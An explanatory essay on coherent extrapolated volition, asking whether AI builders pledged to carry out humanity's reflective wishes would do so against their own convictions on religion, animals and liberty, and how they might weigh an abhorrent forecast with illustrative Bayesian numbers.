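# Would AI builders carry out humanity's extrapolated values against their own convictions?

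## What does a builder promise by promising humanity's extrapolated volition?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those wishes agree. Its builders would get no extra say. Builders here are the people who design, fund or direct the AI and could still change its goal before it starts.

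Suppose a team has promised its funders, its government and the public that its AI will carry out whatever humanity would want on reflection. Before switching the AI on, the team sees a forecast that it will move every human mind into a computer, including the minds of people who object. (Yudkowsky suggests compulsory uploading as one of the things a later humanity might accept that would horrify people today.) The engineers look for a bug and find none. As far as they can tell, humanity would want this if it were better informed, but they think it is monstrous.

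*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page by Yudkowsky on the online reference site Arbital, describes a similar scene with ancient Greeks as the builders. They write a CEV mechanism, look at its output, and recoil because the future it describes has no glorious deaths in battle. Few modern readers will side with the Greeks, but the Greeks have no obvious way to tell that they are the ones in error, and neither does the team. The team's obligations to others at this point depend on what it promised.

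### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's first example, one of two boxes, A and B, holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's usage, is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows where it is and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him.

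An extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. Philosophers have proposed similar ideas. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists Rawls and Goodman's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgements until the two fit, and Harsanyi and Railton's "ideal advisor" theories, which are based on what a better-informed version of a person would advise.

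Hardly anyone would dispute the extrapolation in the example of the diamond in a box. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what code Fred would want in a benevolent AI. Fred would need years of education to answer. By then he would have dropped many of his people's beliefs, and today's Fred might not recognise him. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from the real Fred to the informed one a "dynamic", but admits that the label guarantees nothing, because it could also be given to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

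Yudkowsky would rarely let one person act on another's extrapolated wishes. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to serve that person's real wishes over their protests. People extrapolate badly, and they like to meddle in other people's lives for those people's own good. Yudkowsky thinks machines call for different precautions. So a builder who promises coherent extrapolated volition is promising to let a machine do something the builder should not let a friend or a government do.

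### From one person to everyone

The formula for humanity as a whole has four main clauses. "Knew more" applies to cases like Fred and the boxes. "Thought faster" covers what people would conclude if they had more time to think. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week, see a simpler way and prefer it.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" lets the extrapolation change people's motives as well as their information. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred were reduced, as he himself would wish, he would repudiate the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. If most people resemble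 Fred, the extrapolation would remove much of what the builders fear in other people's values before the AI acts. Yudkowsky thinks most people have some yearning to be better, but he calls his own grounds for this "worthless reasoning".

The last clause, "had grown up farther together", means the AI should model people as they would develop in one another's company, because someone who grew up alone in a padded cell would miss the social pressures that help make people kind.

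How far should anyone trust such an extrapolation? Yudkowsky offers some rough measures, which he expected to replace:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree. At medium distance they would need long education and argument before it looked obvious in hindsight. At long distance they would find it incomprehensible.
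- Spread is unpredictability. Perhaps the most anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as in a person who would turn the banana down if they got it and complain if they didn't.

Coherence is strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle on the point at issue and no strong disagreement to counter it. It differs from a majority vote because a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Blocking an action should take less agreement than starting one. For example, if people extrapolated very far would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, Yudkowsky sees little reason to press cheesecake on anyone but a decent reason to stop people from destroying it.

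A builder who promises CEV does not promise that humanity will turn out to want anything in common. Where people's extrapolated volitions don't cohere, the AI should leave things alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI prevents that, but it stays out of disagreements about pizza toppings. LessWrong's reference page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky explaining that "coherent" restricts the AI to acting where people's volitions agree, and is not a prediction that they will. If the volitions prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

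Under these rules, the forecast in the opening case should surprise the team, because uploading everyone despite objections is a sweeping positive act, the kind that requires the most agreement. But Yudkowsky revised these rules before he published.

### A starting point that may replace itself

He explains in the same text that he had written them while confusing two purposes for CEV. It could be a pleasant world to live in, or it could be an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking humanity what procedure it would rather have. He settled on the initial dynamic. The AI would extrapolate well enough to answer a question like "what code does humanity want to run?", and the answer might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, a legislature, or no AI of this kind.

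If every change requires broad compromise, including dropping that requirement, the programmers' first guess about how much agreement each action needs would be very hard to escape. Yudkowsky concluded that a sufficiently strong agreement might have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

He begins with a collective volition, rather than an AI that grants each person their own wish, because of the same worry about one-way steps. A collective process can decide to give everyone a private sphere, but an individual one can't revise the rules by which people's wishes affect one another. Any error in those rules would last forever.

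This makes the builders' task easier, because they need only a satisfactory starting point and can leave it to humanity to find a perfect one. But the first rewrite may also remove a safeguard they were counting on.

### Why give up the choice?

Under CEV, a builder promises to give their own values no more weight than anyone else's, which can be called an impartiality pledge. Yudkowsky has two main reasons for making it.

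One of Yudkowsky's reasons for using humanity's extrapolated volition is to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny. He calls AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who have done nothing to earn a larger vote than anyone else. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks fairness requires that Dennis own the world. He argues that anyone else advising the programmers would tell them to ignore such claims, if the adviser were forbidden to substitute their own name for Dennis's. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he applies this to himself. He describes himself as strongly individualistic and would like a superintelligence to set up better rules for the world and then fade into the background, but he says he is not allowed to program that preference in.

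In the discussion under that post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a love of fair procedures is still the builder's own love, and that many people would see building an AI to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who splits a pie into three equal shares isn't on the same moral level as someone who grabs the pie, even though the splitter is acting on a value too. That seems to answer the charge of selfishness, but it does less to answer Hanson's other point, that people who never agreed to the procedure may resist it.

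Yudkowsky's second reason addresses those people. A builder who plans to install personal values gives everyone else a motive to stop or outrun the project, and Yudkowsky wants to give people nothing to fight over. Arbital gives the analogy of two scientists whose figures for the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, and a compromise figure would satisfy neither, but both might accept an AI that weighs the evidence. Similarly, people who disagree about values might agree on a question before anyone knows the answer. According to the page, though, this is easier when the AI hasn't produced an answer yet or doesn't reveal it. The team in the opening case no longer has that advantage.

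Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose volitions count, to consist of all living humans, weighted equally. One reason is again to avoid a fight, since living humans are the ones who can protest or withdraw support. Another is that the line is simple to draw. Animals and the dead would count to the extent that living people, once extrapolated, would want them to.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that giving every living person equal weight is as natural a choice as it looks. Others could argue for weighting by present influence, or for including everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would also sharply cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, which makes them an odd way to win those people's cooperation. The objection has force because fairness may favor equal shares, while keeping the peace favors larger shares for whoever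 could wreck the project.

### Asking, leaving alone, running

The pledge can contain three separate promises, and a team might keep some and break others.

A builder can promise to choose whose volitions to extrapolate, and how, without aiming at a favourite result. The choice can't be perfectly neutral. Yudkowsky grants that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision, and that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final outcomes. The promise therefore has to be about the builders' conduct, which outsiders would find hard to check because a definition that someone tuned towards a result can look much like one chosen in good faith.

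A builder can promise not to edit the answer. Yudkowsky says programmers have an unalterable duty not to tinker with a running CEV, even to make well-meant corrections, because tinkering amounts to taking over the world. He declines to write even a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

A builder can also promise to run the result, but Yudkowsky does not. He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Until the AI is irrevocably in motion, its builders may refuse to go on, or leave that decision to a "Last Judge" who sees the predicted result and answers only yes or no. He reasons that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before.

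On his terms, the team that foresees compulsory uploading may veto it by stopping the AI without choosing a replacement goal, but may not redesign the extrapolation until it no longer leads to uploading. This position is coherent but narrower than what the team told the public. A team that promises to "impose nothing on you except what humanity would want" can keep its word by imposing nothing at all. But most people who heard "We will do what humanity would want" would probably take it as a commitment to go ahead. A team that means only the narrower promise should say so while it still needs the public's support.

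### Where the proposal stands

Yudkowsky wrote in the 2004 paper that it was already obsolete, two days after he had called it current. He was correcting his confusion of a starting point with a place to live, and withdrawing the standing he had given the rules that came from it. Some readers have since taken him to have disowned CEV. He warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005, but he kept it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

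He has become more cautious about when to use it. The Arbital page describes CEV as the ideal target for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal, but far too hard for a first attempt. It recommends that a project's first advanced AI do some limited task that gets the world out of immediate danger. The project's members could agree in advance to try CEV afterwards. In a 2023 note on the page, signed with his initials, he doubts that humans at their present level of intelligence should try to implement CEV at all, even after deliberating for a long time.

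The latest restatement appears to be *Aligned to whom?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call CEV "our own stab" at the title's question. They still recommend extrapolating all living humans as a default that people who disagree could settle on, though they don't claim it is ideal. They also want the AI to solve only enough problems to avoid a catastrophically bad outcome. But they regard the subject as a distraction for now. They argue that nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal, so development has to halt whichever goal would be best, and that talk of what to do with a superintelligence tempts people to race for it as a prize.

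The term's meaning has drifted, and in Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) it refers to one man's extrapolated volition. Habryka guesses that even Putin would probably create a good future if he were wiser and didn't need to hold on to power, but still favours broad representation, partly to avoid arms races. Commenters disputed the guess, some arguing that cruelty might survive reflection. Even if Habryka is right about the outcome, an AI that followed one ruler's extrapolated volition would violate an impartiality pledge.

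## Where might the result contradict the builders' convictions?

Builders seem more likely to clash with humanity's extrapolated volition over God, eating meat and other people's freedom than over compulsory uploading, because almost everyone has views about the first three and few people have settled views on uploading. The risk depends on how much the builders' convictions differ from everyone else's today, and on how much of that difference would disappear if people knew more and thought longer.

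Today's distance is hard to measure. The usual stand-ins for AI builders are two online communities that have argued about superintelligence for years: the users of LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate about CEV, and the readers of Astral Codex Ten (ACX), a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Surveys of these communities are a poor guide to builders' views, because respondents choose whether to take part and most will never have a say over an advanced AI's goal. *2023 Survey Results*, by the LessWrong survey's pseudonymous organiser, Screwtape (2024), reports 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023. In 2023 Screwtape advertised the survey in one place after another to see how many answers each would bring, so the sample partly depends on where the notices went. The executives, investors and officials who could overrule an AI's engineers may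 never have visited either site, and there is little reason to think that engineers in China resemble the people who do.

### Religion

About 24% of the world's people, or 1.9 billion, had no religious affiliation in 2020, according to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025). Roughly two-thirds of them live in China. The estimates cover 201 countries and draw on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and population registers, according to Catholic World Report's *Pew report* (2025).

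A LessWrong post, *the general social survey and the acx survey*, compares the 2025 reader survey of the blog ACX with the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults. It classes 77% of the ACX respondents as nonreligious and about 73% of Americans as theists. In LessWrong's 2022 survey, 129 people, or 70.5% of those who answered the question, called themselves atheist and not spiritual, according to *2022 Survey Results*.

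An atheist builder shouldn't assume that the world's 1.9 billion religiously unaffiliated people share atheist convictions. Pew Research Center found that 54% of unaffiliated people in the United States believe in God or a universal spirit, and 69% believe that people have a soul as well as a body. In China, 21% of unaffiliated adults burn incense to worship deities at least a few times a year. A later Pew study (2025) of unaffiliated adults in 22 countries found that many believe in life after death.

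*Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest recent poll of religious belief, based on interviews with more than 50,000 adults in 36 countries. In the median country, 83% believe in God. This doesn't mean that 83% of humanity does, because the median gives Greece the same weight as India, and the poll didn't include China.

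Yudkowsky expects that extrapolating people as if they "knew more" would bring them closer together, because many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts. Whether God exists looks like a question of fact, though not a simple one. If the AI knew the answer, extrapolated people would know it too, and either the believers or the atheists would have to change their minds. He argues that if some scripture really is the source of all goodness, extrapolation would lead people to it.

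Yudkowsky is fairly open about what result he expects. He imagines a team of Islamist programmers who are cautious enough to adopt CEV and who ask only that the AI extrapolate far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam. He would advise them to set up plenty of safeguards before anyone looks at the result, because he doesn't want them to discover "that we'll all end up as atheists" and start meddling. The Islamists and Yudkowsky can accept the same procedure partly because each expects the facts to support their own view.

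Surveys give weak evidence of how more knowledge affects people's beliefs, if schooling can stand in for knowledge. Evans and colleagues found that in more than a dozen countries, people with more education are less likely to believe in God. Among Israelis, 64% of those with a postsecondary education believe in God, compared with 83% of those with less. But more educated people are generally more likely to think there is something spiritual beyond the natural world, though Israel is an exception. In Chile, 73% of people with a postsecondary education think so, compared with 54% of those with less. Similarly, younger adults are less likely to believe in God, but in about half the countries they are more likely to believe that animals can have spirits.

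Schooling is a weak proxy for knowing what a superintelligence knows, and educated people also differ from others in age and income. Still, these figures only partly support a builder's expectation that better-informed people would become secular materialists.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. In the Philippines, 99% of adults believe in God, yet 59% chose "the natural world is all there is" over the statement that there is something spiritual beyond it. The question may have translated badly, or many people's beliefs may be muddled, in which case an AI would have to work out which belief they would keep.

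Religious wishes might also persist after people learn the facts and lose the beliefs behind them. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred, who wanted to kill Steve, also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. That hope grows stronger over the years, even after Fred learns that celestial beings are a myth. Billions of former believers might still want ritual, modesty, or a life of obedience to something greater than themselves, and might want the world arranged to encourage these things. An atheist builder who had counted on people giving up their religious beliefs could see that happen and still dislike the result.

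The verdict on compulsory uploading could also depend on a religious question, whether people have souls. Someone who thinks a copied mind would leave the soul behind has an excellent reason to refuse. If there are no souls, people might drop that objection under extrapolation. If there are, the team was right to be horrified by the forecast, and an extrapolation that worked properly should have detected the problem.

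Many religious differences may not need resolving. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) argues that an AI with well-chosen values need not make everyone agree, because with enough resources it could shape a world where groups that disagree live side by side. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, goes further by not assuming that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint. A builder who dislikes worship could then live among people who don't worship. Coexistence works less well for believers who feel bound to save their neighbours, and worst when the dispute is about how one group treats a third party that never consented, such as animals.

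### Animals and a determined minority

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied AI safety research with money and staff. Close to half of respondents to the movement's surveys are vegetarian or vegan, while a large majority of people in nearly every country eat meat. Most effective altruists don't build AI, so the surveys are weak evidence about any particular company. But a builder could plausibly have strong views about factory farming that only a small minority of people share.

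More knowledge might change some minds, for example about how much a caged hen suffers, but it would be unwise to count on that, since people already think quite highly of animals. In the median country in the survey by Evans and colleagues, 62% believe that animals can have spirits or spiritual energies. In Argentina, a country famous for its beef, 76% do. Having a spirit isn't the same as being able to suffer, and the question wasn't about farming, but people can evidently hold such beliefs and still eat meat. Two people could agree on every fact about the hen and still disagree about how much her suffering counts against cheap eggs. That would be a true difference in values, one that would remain after both had learned and reflected as far as they could.

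Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that animal-rights activists don't need to seize control of the AI. He doubts that most people would benefit much from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be enough to prevent it. He draws on Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", a method for someone torn between several ethical theories. Each theory gets a limited amount of influence, as if it had delegates in a parliament, and most of that influence can be used on the decisions that are most important by its standards.

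An example with invented numbers shows what the claim depends on. Suppose 90 out of every 100 people want cheap meat from farmed animals, 5 object and 5 don't care. We can give each preference a strength and add up the strengths on each side.

| Strength of each meat-eater's preference | Total for cheap meat (90 people) | Total against (5 people at strength 20) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 100 | Animals protected |
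| 1.5 | 135 | 100 | Animals lose |

Meat-eaters outnumber objectors by 18 to 1, so the objectors win only if each of them cares more than 18 times as much as each meat-eater. If the majority's strength is 0.5, the objectors care 40 times as much and win easily, but if it is 1.5, they care only about 13 times as much and lose. The outcome flips when the majority's strength passes 100/90, or about 1.1.

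Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds only if the majority is close to indifferent. That is plausible if people only want the taste and the price, because a superintelligence could presumably supply both without animals. It is less plausible for people who value ranching or hunting as a way of life, or whose religion calls for an animal sacrifice that has no substitute. A builder can't tell from what people eat today how many such people there would be after extrapolation.

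Adding up strengths is only an illustration, since Yudkowsky never gives a formula, and the details he leaves open could determine the outcome. His 2004 rules made it easier to prevent things than to bring them about. That helps the animals if closing the farms counts as prevention. But closing them also interferes with what 90% of people eat, and if the AI doesn't act where people disagree, the farms stay open. Someone also has to decide how one person's 20 compares with another's. Giving everyone equal influence avoids some of that difficulty, but then the objectors have to give up influence elsewhere to protect the animals. Yudkowsky thinks this is fair. An activist might find it more just to build the protection in from the start, but Yudkowsky replies that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to the activist rather than to anyone else.

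A bigger worry is that weighting desires by strength gives cruel desires as much weight as equally strong compassionate ones. If strengths were simply added up, 5 people who each wanted to see animals suffer with a strength of 20 would outweigh 90 people who each objected with a strength of 1.

Bostrom's original parliamentary proposal has a related flaw, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023 and credited to Thomas Cederborg. The delegates bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate will become dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, so that heaven scores 1, hell −100 and nothing 0. If talks break down, everyone else faces a 99% chance of at most 1 and a 1% chance of −100, an average of −0.01 at best. They would do slightly better, at 0, by giving the cruel 1% every resource in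 exchange for not being tormented. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point for bargaining. He added that people who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, aren't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

He also describes a case in which even a minority that strongly objects would lose. Suppose 90% of people, however far the AI extrapolated them, would want a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. If they enjoyed being masters enough, they would outweigh everyone who objected. The artificial people, like the hen, would depend for their safety entirely on how much the people being counted cared about them.

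### Extrapolating the animals too

Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023) proposes that an AI extrapolate the values of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including many animals, such as hens, and perhaps future digital minds. Under this proposal, called "Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition", the AI would build a model of each animal's mind and extrapolate from that, without changing the animal itself.

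Moret compares extrapolating only humans' values to extrapolating only those of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. The men or the executive might, on reflection, care about everyone else equally, but few people would take that chance if they could include everyone from the start. Moret thinks animals deserve the same precaution, and need it more, because people care most about those who resemble them and because humans already inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for the sake of taste. If men had treated women as people treat broiler chickens, he argues, nobody would trust men's extrapolated volition to look after women.

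That seems a good answer to the assurance that humans would protect animals if they thought about it long enough. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's other reasons for leaving animals out, one of which is that animals can't withdraw their support from the project.

If the AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could cheat by creating vast numbers of digital minds with trivial wishes. Moret would therefore have it satisfy only those who exist when it decides, and add newcomers once they arrive. The people and animals already counted would know that any new mind would get a say, so they would have reason to be careful about which minds they created. If they still created a world full of suffering creatures, those creatures' wishes would count immediately, and Moret thinks the AI would almost certainly intervene.

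Moret's proposal could horrify builders for a different reason. Yudkowsky warns on Arbital that extrapolated animals might want very strange things. For instance, they might outvote humanity and choose to become god-emperors ruling over other suffering animals. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel's extrapolated volition would look like, but considers harm to humans implausible. That is hard to accept without further safeguards, because insects vastly outnumber people. If they qualify as possibly sentient and count equally, human wishes might hardly affect the result. Moret presents his case as a strong reason, but one that other considerations could outweigh, and he leaves open whether anyone should try his version in practice.

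A team might include animals on principle, because it thinks every sentient being has a claim to be heard, or because it has worked out that extrapolating only humans' volitions would keep the farms open. In the second case, the team is choosing whose volitions to extrapolate to get the result it wants. Moret's argument contains some of each motive, since he appeals both to the unfairness of exclusion and to the suffering it might cause.

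### Rights that no majority can remove

*2022 Survey Results* reports that libertarian was the most common label in LessWrong's 2022 survey, chosen by 56 people, or 33.9% of those who answered the question. But *the general social survey and the acx survey* reports that the 2025 ACX survey, which asked about party, found 65% Democrats, 10% Republicans and 22% in a mixed group that includes libertarians, socialists and others. So even these overlapping communities don't give a clear picture of what builders think about liberty. One-third is probably far above the global share of libertarians, though the label means little in many countries, which makes a direct comparison unreliable.

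A builder has the most to fear from the result if they think people have rights that no majority may remove, however wise it has become. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky includes a long exchange with Christian Rovner, a reader who holds this view.

Rovner starts with a discomfort he can't explain. Yudkowsky had imagined discovering that he belonged to the 5% of humanity whose considered philosophy was pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away his one chance to free everyone. He answered "the hell with it", since this would still be better than being dead. He had also written that 80% of humanity, once extrapolated, might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to make sure the 20% grew up selfish too, and he called this a real possibility.

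Yudkowsky suggests that Rovner is uncomfortable because he believes some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, while CEV would put them to a vote. But an AI can only learn what an inalienable right is from people who believe in one. If most of extrapolated humanity doesn't, the majority might win. Rovner might also object if a small minority's idea of an inalienable right had power over him.

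"Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answers. He doesn't want to impose libertarianism on anyone, he explains, because libertarianism is about not imposing.

Yudkowsky tells builders not to impose their convictions on humankind. If the programmers wrote in a right that humanity couldn't remove, they would be deciding the matter for everybody, which he regards as taking over the world. He writes, "Either humanity has the power of determination, or the programmers do." A builder who can't accept this has only the veto.

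This is persuasive as an account of what an impartiality pledge requires. A Catholic builder could call the sanctity of life inalienable, a socialist could say the same of a right to housing, and each would be as sure as Rovner. But Yudkowsky hasn't shown that Rovner is wrong about liberty, and he doesn't claim to have. He concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting point that allows coercion. He also uses "impose" in a sense that libertarians reject, because to Rovner, stopping a majority from coercing someone doesn't impose anything on the majority.

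Yudkowsky also relies on his argument that only a collective starting point leaves room to change course. This is a good reason for caution if the collective keeps its options open, but a much weaker one in the case that worried Rovner. A majority that disenfranchised the minority, or reshaped the minority's members until they no longer minded, would also have taken an irreversible step, and the people who would have wanted to reverse it would be gone.

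Yudkowsky guesses that whatever replaces the initial dynamic will contain a bill of rights, and that humanity may make it binding forever. He also predicts that people will later insist the rights should never have been open to a vote.

More knowledge might bring the two men together, since some disputes about liberty are partly factual, such as whether banning a drug does more harm than the drug. Yudkowsky's own history, though only one case, suggests that reflection can also move people on the parts that aren't factual. He used to be a libertarian who would have ruled out even the slightest touch without consent, but after learning and thinking more, he was no longer sure.

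Yudkowsky's hardest example doesn't depend on anyone lacking facts. Suppose an AI carried out every individual's extrapolated wishes, including those of infants. Parents expect a six-month-old to become an adult human, but the infant doesn't yet want that, so its own volition, taken literally, might lead it to become some other kind of mind entirely. Yudkowsky thinks allowing this would be following philosophy off a cliff, but he admits that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it and might condemn him for wanting to interfere. Living in separate communities wouldn't settle the dispute, because it is about what a community may do to a child born into it.

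In that case humanity would have turned out more libertarian than the AI's builder, and the builder would be the one who wanted to coerce. Yudkowsky asks who would volunteer to be the Last Judge, who would look at the bereft parents, read the philosophers' justifications and decide whether to shut the AI down.

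## If the result looks abhorrent, who is mistaken?

A Last Judge who recoils at the sight of the bereft parents still has to work out what the recoil means, and so does the team that foresees compulsory uploading. Their horror has three possible explanations:

- The extrapolation is faulty. The machine has misjudged what humanity would want, perhaps because of a bug or a poor model of how people change their minds.
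- The builders are mistaken. The machine is right about humanity, and the builders would want the same thing if they knew more and had thought longer.
- There is a true difference in values. The machine is right about humanity, and the builders would still object however much they learned.

If the extrapolation is faulty, the team should stop and look for the error. Stopping wouldn't break the team's promise to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition, because the machine has produced something else. If the builders are mistaken, they should let the AI go ahead, since they would drop their objection if they understood more. Only a true difference in values creates a lasting conflict between the impartiality pledge and the builders' convictions. Further testing and reflection won't resolve that conflict, so the team must either go ahead or use its veto.

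When a reader asked what happens if someone disagrees with a CEV, Yudkowsky gave versions of all these explanations and added two more. The person who disagrees might be someone who would find fault with any result, or a different starting procedure might have produced a different result.

### An example with invented numbers

The team can't tell from its horror alone which explanation is true, but it can consider how likely each one was beforehand. Suppose that before looking, the team gives a 10% chance to a fault in the machine, 20% to being mistaken itself, and 10% to a true difference in values. The remaining 60% goes to agreement, in which the machine works and the builders like what it finds. Suppose also that the result would look abhorrent 90% of the time in each of the first three cases, and never in the case of agreement.

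Using Bayes' rule, the team multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing this evidence if that explanation were true. This gives 0.09 for a fault, 0.18 for mistaken builders, 0.09 for a true difference and 0 for agreement, which add up to 0.36. Dividing each figure by 0.36 gives 25% for a fault, 50% for mistaken builders and 25% for a true difference, so the team's best guess should be that it is mistaken.

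Suppose that nobody has tested the machine much, so the team starts with a 40% chance of a fault and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. The same calculation gives 67% for a fault, 22% for mistaken builders and 11% for a true difference. The table adds two variations.

| Starting assumptions | Faulty extrapolation | Mistaken builders | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fault, 20% mistaken, 10% true difference | 25% | 50% | 25% |
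| 40% fault, the rest scaled down | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| 40% fault, but the machine then passes a test that catches 80% of faults | 29% | 48% | 24% |
| 10% fault, 10% mistaken, 20% true difference | 25% | 25% | 50% |

(The percentages are rounded. The test is one that a sound machine always passes, and the faults it misses look abhorrent as often as the others.)

The case for deferring to the machine therefore depends heavily on how well the team has tested it. Even a 25% chance of a fault is alarming in an AI that nobody can recall. Suppose an impartial team counts any correct result as good, including one it will always dislike. With a 25% chance of a fault, it should stop if a faulty result would be more than three times as bad as a correct one would be good, both measured against stopping. A faulty superintelligence might kill everyone, so most people would put the ratio far above three.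 At a ratio of 99, running the AI makes sense only if the chance of a fault is below 1%. A team that thinks it is probably mistaken therefore still has good reason to keep looking for a bug.

### Testing an answer nobody knows

Yudkowsky's general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. He applies this rule to the checking as well, so before anyone sets the AI irrevocably in motion, it should have proved much better than its programmers at judging whether such an AI works sensibly. He also warns that parts that each deserve trust may fail when combined.

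Some of this looks feasible. Yudkowsky treats extrapolation as an approximate answer to a factual question, such as what you would think if you gained new knowledge, spent a year thinking, or had another fifty years to grow up. A team could test the one-year version by having the machine predict how volunteers' opinions will change after a year of study, then checking the predictions when the year is over. Success would be encouraging, but it would be much weaker evidence that the machine can predict changes of mind that no living person has gone through.

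Such a test might also miss some faults. Yudkowsky wants the AI to model people without making the models conscious, since otherwise it would be creating and discarding people. He worries that this restriction could bias the extrapolation, or block it on particular questions, such as which simulations are conscious. The team should therefore be suspicious of a forecast of compulsory uploading, because whether uploading saves people or kills them may depend on whether the copies are conscious.

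The team could also use the machine to extrapolate the builders' volitions separately. If the builders would come to favour uploading too, a true difference in values looks unlikely. But the same fault could corrupt both extrapolations, so their agreement wouldn't show that the machine works.

### Americans in 1800

The invented numbers are based on the assumption that a correct result would look abhorrent to mistaken builders as often as a faulty one would. Yudkowsky argues for something like this mainly by imagining how Americans in 1800 would see America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad to find slavery gone, while others would see the federal government forcing every state to accept a few people's opinion that Black people were people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. *The Matrix*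 and the dancers on MTV would shock them too.

Yudkowsky concludes that something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify people today, because moral progress should expose some ordinary practice of ours as a crime, as it did with slavery. His candidates include sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. History gives some support to this humility about our own moral views. According to *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid a moral catastrophe such as slavery or the subjugation of women. Many of them presumably saw nothing wrong with it.

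The comparison is persuasive partly because its readers share the values of 2000. Suppose slavery had instead spread to every state by then. An abolitionist from 1800 would have been just as horrified, and right, while the slaveholders of 2000 might have called the abolitionist a barbarian. So the comparison shows that good futures can look abhorrent, but bad ones can look just as abhorrent. The change in values from 1800 to 2000 also wasn't an extrapolation. Wars, laws and advertising changed Americans' minds, and nobody had checked whether the people of 1800 would have wanted to be influenced in these ways.

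The team is in danger of rejecting a whole future because of its most shocking feature, like the abolitionist who turns against abolition because of interracial marriage.

Builders also disagree about how strange a good future should look. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures have recognisably human values, and an opposing view, on which great futures must be radically different from today, even in their values. Someone with the first view will take an alien result as a sign of a fault. Suppose correct results looked abhorrent to the team only 30% of the time, while faulty ones still did 90% of the time. An abhorrent result would then raise the chance of a fault in the original example from 25% to 50%.

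### A result without moral authority

Yudkowsky writes that "a CEV has no moral authority", and that he would be under no obligation to move his opinions towards humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. He describes it as something humans made that reflects humanity in an odd but useful way. It would probably look for a course that is good enough for a wide range of things people might want, so it may not match any individual's best decision, or even the best vote of a real, grown-up humanity. He also says there are things he would refuse to help people get, even if they wanted them coherently.

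On this view, deferring in action doesn't require deferring in belief. A citizen who loses a referendum can accept the outcome and still think the majority was wrong. Similarly, the team could let humanity have its way over uploading without deciding that uploading is right. It would defer because doing so is fair, whether or not the result is wise.

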